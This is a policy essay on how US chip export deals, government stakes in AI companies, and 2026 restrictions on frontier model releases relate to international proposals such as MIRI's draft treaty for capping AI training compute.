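In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip weak enough to have escaped earlier controls. That August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume selling such chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The government never put the deal into a regulation. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of the money but published no rule, Fortune (2025) reports. She later said Nvidia wouldn't have to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China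 Sales*.

Nvidia had little to pay anyway, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. By November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under the licences, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). The US government's share would have been $7.5 million, and it is unclear whether it collected the money.

In December 2025 Trump offered a similar deal for the H200, a much more powerful chip, and raised the government's share to 25 per cent. This time the administration gave the deal a legal form, which Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau began judging licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The next day Trump put a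 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips imported into the United States for use elsewhere.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the licences require an inspection in the United States before the chips go to China, so each chip incurs the tariff when it enters the country. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, and this route makes the government's share a tax on imports. Industry executives told the Financial Times that the administration designed the route partly to protect the arrangement from legal challenges, according to *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026).

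Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff brought in about $600 million, roughly what the federal government collects in an hour. The previous quarter's sales would have added less than $250 million, since Nvidia (2026) put them at under 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's income tax expense for that earlier quarter was $11.8 billion, though not all of it goes to the federal government.

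The income may already have ended. On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports. So far, China's government has done more than the American one to keep this income small.

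### Was a security control for sale?

Critics in Congress saw the H200 deal as a sale of national security. A 25 per cent levy does not make the chips less useful to China's army, and if they don't help the army, it is hard to see why companies should need a licence. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued at a hearing on 14 January that private Chinese companies were buying chips for uses that would ultimately help the military. He had already introduced a bill that would give Congress 30 days' notice of each licence, as it gets for arms sales. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the committee that Congress should reverse the policy.

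The administration could reply that it attached real conditions. An independent laboratory must confirm each product's performance, exporters must show how their customers will keep out unauthorised users, and the computing power sold to China must stay below half of what American customers receive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the American industry.

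The government had no share of the sales until it relaxed the controls, so the income can't have caused the relaxation. It could have made officials keen to approve licences afterwards, and there is some evidence of this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This is the nearest thing to a record of an office with a stake in the sales pressuring a regulator. But Kessler may have been carrying out a policy that Trump announced after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. Nvidia won these changes without having the government as a shareholder, and $600 million seems too little to explain why a president would overrule his own party's China hawks.

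### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's first attempt at a release policy shows its reluctance. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the change followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

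Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can volunteer to show the government such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and then help choose those partners. The 30-day period therefore starts before limited release, earlier than many news reports implied. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licences for developing or releasing models.

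Because developers can decline to take part, the order doesn't count as a limit.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models it had just launched, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the company's most capable model for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for a smaller set of customers. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody to be sure of complying.

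The letter didn't explain the security concern. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

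The Commerce Department used its export-control powers, since American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. In practice, the control also restricted release to Americans.

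By late June, some users had regained access to Mythos 5, after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Commerce lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

### The request to OpenAI

The government treated OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every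 relevant part of government had tested the model.

No law compelled OpenAI to agree. It began a limited preview on 26 June, sharing customers' names with officials and getting their feedback, and said this shouldn't become the "long-term default". The White House then cleared a general release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

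| Measure | What it restricted | Authority | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Nothing binding; early government access to models | Presidential order; developers volunteer | No end date |
| Directive to Anthropic, 12 June | Foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; in practice everyone's | Export-control law | 18 days |
| Request to OpenAI, late June | Release of GPT-5.6 beyond approved customers | None; OpenAI agreed | About two weeks |
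| Remote-access rule, November | Chips abroad that serve Chinese companies, and chip sales to more countries | Export-control law | From 19 November, no end date |

Sacks protested on X, writing that Trump had declared a global AI race a year earlier and chosen to win it by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* notes that Chinese developers faced no such delays, and that two security evaluations had found their systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. If that is right, holding back American models kept fewer dangerous tools out of circulation than officials hoped. Other critics objected to the method. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime", and others complained that it had no published criteria or appeal process.

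These controls count against the claim, but less than they might seem. Intel's shares hit their record on 22 June, ten days after the directive, so Washington was restricting frontier models when its stake in the industry was worth the most on paper. However, a release control barely affects a chipmaker, and the government owned no part of either laboratory. Altman was discussing giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI at the time, but even an owner would have lost little from a two-week delay, because customers could keep using older models.

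The two cases also differ in that OpenAI, which was offering shares, got a polite request, while Anthropic, which wasn't, got a binding order. OpenAI had been consulting officials before the directive went out and hadn't yet launched its model, which probably explains the difference better than the share offer does, though the difference should worry critics of public stakes. Trump's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, which began months before the share talks became public, could also explain it.

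### The November chip rule

The export bureau's rule of November 2026 is a harder test, since it threatened the sales of an industry in which the government held shares and from which it earned income. Chinese companies had been getting around the limits on chip exports by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre providing "significant" computing power to such companies needs a licence for its advanced American chips under the rule. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

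The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At its recent profit margin and tax rate, Nvidia would then pay $5 billion to $7 billion less in tax, around ten times the tariff on a quarter's H200 sales. Kress expected no overall loss because other customers were waiting for chips, and if she was right, the rule cost the treasury very little.

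Extra tariff income is very unlikely to have been the aim of the rule, because Beijing was already turning away the licensed H200 chips that bring in tariffs, and Nvidia stopped shipping them that same week. In theory, the rule does push Chinese customers towards those chips, since it restricts rented chips, which bring Washington no tariff, and seems to leave licensed H200 sales alone.

The rule also restores licence requirements for groups of countries that, according to Nvidia's description of the older controls, include Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Emirati investment in American data centres apparently didn't prevent this, although Washington's exemptions for particular companies, such as G42, may survive.

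Commerce has several reasons to go easy on chipmakers. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement from its Bureau of Industry and Security, oddly credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, at whose direction Commerce released it. Perhaps the White House no longer trusted Commerce, which held the shares and licensed the exports, or perhaps Commerce wanted the industry to blame somebody else. Either way, other parts of the government pushed through a rule that Commerce might not have written, which is roughly what separating investor from regulator should achieve.

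### The talks with Beijing

A state that co-invests in AI should find it harder to promise limits to another government than to set them at home. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure commits either country to limit AI.

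Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he didn't describe them. China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control", Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

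So the most specific promise comes only from one side's treasury secretary. Both governments can interpret it as they like, and neither has anything to verify. The atmosphere was also poor, because China's commerce ministry had warned on 17 November of countermeasures against the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The talks are weak evidence about American stakes, since a vague promise costs an investor nothing and neither government seems to have proposed a training limit.

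### Explaining the changes

AI models' new hacking abilities best explain the June measures. The order defines covered models by those abilities, the directive followed a report about a jailbreak, and the source on GPT-5.6 gave the same reason. The timing also fits. Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model in April because of its hacking skills, and within about two months an administration that had opposed AI regulation for more than a year changed course. Anthropic's complaint that the evidence was thin may well be fair, but fear can lead officials to act anyway.

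Public opinion probably mattered less in June. Many voters were uneasy about AI, as the title of AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), suggests. But a president trying to please them would be unlikely to shorten the review period from 90 days to 30 and sign the order in private. The November rule came after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, when, as Morrison Foerster notes, many people expected intense congressional oversight of chip exports. It also came just after Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia, while the smuggling of its chips to China was in the news. Those pressures may have sped up the rule, though Mast and other Republicans had wanted tighter controls since January.

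Rivalry with China explains more than any other factor, both when the government limited AI and when it held back. It explains Trump's fear that vetting would weaken America's technological edge, which PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports as his reason for postponing the order. It also explains why the controls on American models were so brief and why the government closed the rental route. But it poorly explains the decision to sell H200 chips to China. A government worried above all about losing to China wouldn't sell it powerful chips unless it accepted Huang's argument about market share, which most of the experts at the January hearing rejected.

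That leaves the H200 sales as the main case where money could have weakened a limit, and even there trade diplomacy and Nvidia's lobbying explain most of the decision. The government received trivial sums, but it may have expected far more, since neither it nor Nvidia could be sure that Beijing would reject the chips.

### Nothing limited training

Every binding American measure in these two years concerned who could buy chips or use a finished model. None capped the size of a training run, and the June order disclaimed any power to require licences for developing models.

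A government protecting its stake would control releases but not cap training, because release controls leave chip orders intact and a training cap might not. But a government that owned nothing and feared losing an AI race would do the same, because a cap on American companies alone would help China catch up. The lack of a training limit therefore isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

Export policy separates the motives of investment and rivalry a little better, because an investor should want chips sold everywhere, while a nervous rival should want them kept from China. Washington acted more like an investor in January 2026 and more like a rival in November, when its Intel shares were worth nearly three times what it had paid. Its ownership stakes changed little in between, so something else must explain the shift.

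The pattern has a more mundane legal explanation. Commerce could stop Fable 5 with one letter because export controls already existed, whereas a general training cap would probably need an act of Congress. Officials in a hurry use the powers they already have, which in this case covered foreigners and exports.

If China offered a training cap that bound both countries equally, with inspections, the deal would remove much of Washington's fear of falling behind but would still reduce demand for chips. Refusing it would therefore look more like an effort to protect US investments than a response to that fear. Beijing doesn't seem to have made such an offer, so Washington hasn't had to accept or refuse one.

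## Bargaining over training limits between states with and without stakes

Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to have proposed a training cap. The most detailed guide to what one would involve is therefore a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that fears superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty article by article, with numbers for most of the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

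### What the draft would require

The draft limits the computation used in training because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

- Governments would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. That is about 1 per cent of a recent frontier run, and a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to hand over its code and data beforehand and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing.
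- Below 10^22 operations, developers would need no permission.

People could keep using existing models, but further training of them couldn't exceed 10^23 operations. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a cap on computation alone would gradually become less effective.

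The draft would give each government 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Even at full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so the draft can exempt smaller clusters. Governments would update their list of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They couldn't spread chips over more places than inspectors can cover, which would be a problem for the UAE if it scatters its data centres to protect them from missiles.

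### Who would have to sign

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore makes the United States and China the founding members of its governing council and gives each a veto.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, adds every other country that hosts advanced chipmaking. The most important of these is Taiwan, which many governments don't recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in its present form but considers itself bound by it and lets inspectors in. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

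Both proposals would deny advanced chips to countries that stay out. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its draft would also recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against sites developing superintelligence if sanctions and other methods failed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews technical ways to check compliance with an agreement on training limits, such as tracking chips and inspecting sites. Its scope excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the ones a state's investments would affect.

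### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a government accepts a cap when

harm avoided > loss on its assets + lost growth + lost military advantage

The harm a country avoids is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage the catastrophe would do to that country. Asset losses include only losses on what the state itself owns. Falls in private share prices, and in the tax revenue from those shares, count under growth.

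In a hypothetical example with three countries, Chipland is a large economy whose companies own most of the world's AI chips, and its government holds a few shares in those companies. Hostland is a small, rich country whose government has bought shares in AI laboratories and built data centres for foreign tenants. Farmland is the same size as Hostland, but its government has made neither investment.

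Suppose a catastrophe would cost each country two years of output, and a tight cap like MIRI's would reduce its probability by 2 percentage points but would collapse unless all three countries signed. Chipland produces $20 trillion a year, so the cap is worth 2 per cent of $40 trillion to it, or $800 billion. Hostland and Farmland each produce $500 billion a year, so it is worth $20 billion to each.

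| $ billion | Chipland | Hostland | Farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight cap: harm avoided | 800 | 20 | 20 |
| Loss on state assets | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Lost growth | 600 | 5 | 5 |
| Lost military advantage | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost | 720 | 25 | 5 |
| Decision | Sign | Refuse | Sign |
| Loose cap: harm avoided | 400 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost | 345 | 8 | 2 |
| Decision | Sign | Sign | Sign |

Hostland refuses the tight cap only because it owns shares and data centres. Without them, it would face the same $5 billion cost as Farmland and would sign.

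### When fear outweighs the stake

Dividing the total cost by the damage gives the smallest fall in risk that would persuade each government. For the tight cap, this is 0.5 percentage points for Farmland, 1.8 for Chipland and 2.5 for Hostland.

Hostland's stake therefore matters only if its government thinks the cap would cut the risk by between 0.5 and 2.5 points. If it expects a smaller cut, it would refuse even if it owned nothing, and if it expects a larger one, it would sign despite its losses. Chipland's range is tiny because selling all its shares would lower its threshold only from 1.8 to 1.75 points. Chipland resembles the United States, where the government's holdings are small compared with everything else it could lose.

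A cap could cost Chipland's treasury money even if private companies own the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington could use eminent domain to bring chips into monitored sites, and it would have to compensate the owners. Five American companies held the equivalent of about 14 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Buying them all at the 2025 price would cost about $440 billion, which is 8 per cent of a year's federal receipts and some 35 times what the government would lose if its Intel shares halved in value. This is an upper limit, because a law could make companies admit inspectors without the government buying any chips, older chips are worth less, and some of the chips are abroad.

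The answers change again once each government considers what the others will do. If Chipland expects a rival to refuse, its own pause might cut the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, worth $100 billion, while its military loss might rise to $400 billion. It would then give up about $1 trillion for little benefit. This is by far the largest change in the example, and shareholdings don't cause it.

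Hostland has the opposite temptation, to stay out and keep its data centres full. If Chipland and its rival have already signed, it gets most of the safety whether or not it joins. Denying chips to countries that don't sign removes the advantage of staying out. Hostland's chips would age without replacement and its foreign tenants would leave, so it would lose roughly the same $25 billion either way and might as well sign. The threat works only on countries that import their chips, as the UAE does and China increasingly does not.

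The model adds up costs more neatly than real governments do. It leaves out the kind of local lobbying that kept Canada defending asbestos, so it probably understates how much a small stake can matter.

### Caps above and below current use

A cap set above current use would keep Hostland's data centres busy, so the loose cap in the table costs it only $6 billion in asset value, mostly from its laboratory shares, and $2 billion in growth. It also prevents less, so the table shows half the reduction in risk. Hostland still signs, because its costs fall by two-thirds and the benefit by only half.

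An investor should be wary of even a generous cap, though, because it would have to fall over time. If the computation needed for a given ability drops to a third every year, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^24 in just over four years to hold ability steady. *Keep the Future Human* would therefore let the international agency lower its limit. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Hostland has no seat on that council, so it would be trusting two larger states not to tighten the cap after it signed. A Gulf state would probably bargain hard for a seat, or for a fixed period in which the cap couldn't change.

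Some arms treaties have set limits below existing levels. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty, which required Washington and Moscow each to retire more than four thousand warheads. The governments owned these weapons outright, so owning an asset doesn't rule out destroying it when a rival does the same. But battleships cost money to run and earned nothing, whereas data centres bring in rent, on which lenders often have a claim.

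Waiting makes a cap harder for investor states to accept. If Hostland tripled its holdings, its threshold for the tight cap would rise from 2.5 to 6.5 points. Waiting could also change which cap is needed. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. Those controls would directly restrict Hostland's data centres, so a state that owns data centres has some reason to prefer an early limit on training to a late limit on use.

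### Pushers, draggers, bystanders and intermediates

Political scientists have a simple scheme for this kind of bargaining, drawn from environmental treaties. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002), which restates an explanation the two first published in 1994, sorts countries by how badly a problem would hurt them and how much it would cost them to fix.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
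|---|---|---|
| Low cost of the rules | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost of the rules | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict rules and draggers resist them, while the other two groups fall between. Farmland is a pusher. Hostland and Chipland are intermediates because they would lose a lot under strict rules but would also be hurt by a catastrophe. A pusher that buys data centres can become an intermediate, but it becomes a dragger only if it also believes the danger is small. The governments that resist limits most should therefore be those that invest heavily and doubt the risk.

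The scheme has a mixed record. It largely predicted countries' positions on protecting the ozone layer. On acid rain it explained the pushers well, but the other three groups mostly behaved alike and did little. The political scientist Ian Rowlands applied it to the climate policies of 24 countries, and 11 acted as it predicted. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also warn that it sorts countries poorly when they barely differ. That could be a problem for AI, because a catastrophe on the scale MIRI fears would hit every country about equally, so the scheme could distinguish them only by the cost of limiting AI.

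Governments do differ in how seriously they take the danger. West Germany changed its position on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how badly their forests had suffered, though the forests had been declining before anyone measured the damage. A serious AI accident could likewise change an investor state's position without changing the value of its assets.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries with anti-pollution technology to sell wanted stricter rules. A country whose companies sold tamper-proof chips or inspection equipment might likewise come to favour a cap on training.

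Payments can also change a country's position. In the example, Hostland is $5 billion short of accepting the tight cap and Farmland is $15 billion ahead, so Farmland could pay Hostland $6 billion and both would be better off. If Chipland were unwilling, Farmland could not afford to buy its consent. Transfers work best when they are small for the giver and large for the receiver, but here the countries most eager to pay are mostly small. A single payment might not secure Hostland's full compliance, since Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect countries with high costs to comply only partly after they sign. Farmland would probably want to pay in yearly instalments and stop if Hostland cheated.

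### Votes on one side and chips on the other

States without stakes have far more votes in the UN General Assembly than investor states do, but they can't use them to impose a cap because the Assembly's resolutions aren't binding on such matters. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match either country across the whole of AI and shouldn't try, but need enough capacity of their own to still be able to choose between the two.

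On the forum LessWrong, eva b describes a paper's more ambitious plan for middle powers to sign a binding agreement against superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers. The plan is meant to avoid the "Vassal's Wager", in which a smaller country allies itself with a superpower and hopes the winner of the race will respect its independence. The UAE's bargain with Washington already looks a little like this wager.

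Such a group could make a cap more legitimate, which might make it easier for Washington and Beijing to sign without seeming to give in to each other. It could also use access to its markets as leverage. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to shut out AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements, and the EU already has the legal power to order a model off its market. Losing Europe would cost an American laboratory revenue, but it could still train its next model.

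Control over chipmaking gives a handful of states more leverage than that.

| State | What its companies control | What its government has at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced AI chips, at TSMC | About 6% of TSMC, through a state fund |
| Netherlands | ASML, the only seller of the most advanced chip-printing machines | No shares in ASML, but jobs and tax |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | State-backed loans and investments in chips and AI |
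| Japan | Many chipmaking materials and machines | Subsidies for and shares in Rapidus |
| United States | Chip design, design software, other key machines | Intel shares, tax on chip profits |
| China | Refining of rare earths and other minerals | Stakes in its own chipmakers |

None of these states is in Farmland's position. Taiwan's government may be the most exposed of any. If TSMC were worth $1 trillion, the state's holding would be worth about $60 billion, and losing half of that would cost roughly 30 per cent of a year's central government revenue, compared with 13 per cent for the UAE on the same test. A tight cap would also hurt the exports of every state in the table, so the states best able to enforce one from outside would lose business by doing so. Japan's diplomacy also favours building more. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign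 Affairs presents minerals, energy, computing power and chip factories as the foundation for shared growth.

An embargo on chipmaking inputs would also take time to work, because it would stop new chips but leave existing ones running. Scher and colleagues think a cap that ignored existing chips would fail. AI chips age within a few years, so a long embargo would eventually have much the same effect as a cap. But an American embargo in return would probably hit the Dutch or the Taiwanese at once, since they depend on Washington for parts or protection.

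### What states have signed and refused

No government appears to have endorsed a numerical cap on training, so positions on much weaker texts have to serve as a substitute.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, China, France, India, Japan, Canada and dozens of other countries signed a statement on open and ethical AI. Counts range from 58 countries in The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) to 64 signatories, including organisations, in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and a British spokesperson complained that the text said little about global governance. The US government did not yet own Intel shares, and Britain had not yet announced its £2 billion for computing and AI companies. China had already capitalised the third phase of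 its chip fund when it signed.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, from September 2025, does not help in comparing governments because its backers were individuals and organisations. They included 11 former heads of state and ministers, who no longer controlled government budgets. The backers asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and with less than a month left, no binding agreement appears close.

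By 2026 AI had become a routine subject at the United Nations. All 193 member states took part in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and the next session is due in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

The closest thing so far to a call for limits came the same week. Aguirre reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), apparently covering the same text, says the leaders urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. During its Security Council presidency, France held the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House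 science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the meeting that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

In late November a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which left out military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant reports 42. The draft mainly affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together, so voting against it did not mean opposing limits. Canada said its objections were mostly procedural, and Norway voted no two months after leading the declaration on human control.

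| State | Public money in AI | Supported | Declined or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intel shares; stake ratio 0.23% | A US–China channel for AI incidents | Paris statement; any international scheme to govern AI; November draft |
| China | Chip fund; stake ratio 0.8% | Paris statement; human control of AI | Calls to slow development |
| UAE | Laboratory shares and data centres; stake ratio up to 13% | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nothing clear on binding limits |
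| France | Up to €10 billion through Bpifrance | Paris statement; Security Council meeting | November draft, with the EU |
| Britain | £2 billion for computing and companies | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement; November draft |
| Japan | Rapidus | Paris statement | November draft |
| Norway | AI shares through its wealth fund | September declaration on human control | November draft |
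| Finland | Possible host of an EU gigafactory | September declaration on human control | November draft, with the EU |
| Zambia | No large investment known | | Abstained on the November draft, over funding for poor countries to take part |

Norway has a large stake in AI companies but may have less reason than other owners to resist training limits. Its wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion and owns roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including those of the biggest AI companies. Even if only a tenth of the fund were in AI, that would be $200 billion, five times the Emirati holdings. But the fund's investments are spread across the whole economy, and Norway's spending rule would cushion the government's budget against a slump in AI shares, just as it does against a fall in oil income.

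The table can't support a firm conclusion about stakes. It covers only nine states, two of them EU members that take a common position, and the texts require almost nothing. A state can readily sign an agreement once complying is easy, as Japan did when it ratified the tobacco convention early. Rich countries can also afford AI investments and are mostly American allies that tend to vote against Russian drafts, so investment and votes against those drafts would be correlated at the UN even if neither caused the other.

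Finland and Norway come closest to a fair comparison. Both are rich Nordic democracies and they led the same declaration, but Norway has an enormous holding of AI shares and Finland has very little. However, the declaration set no cap, so Norway didn't have to decide how much of its fund it would give up for one.
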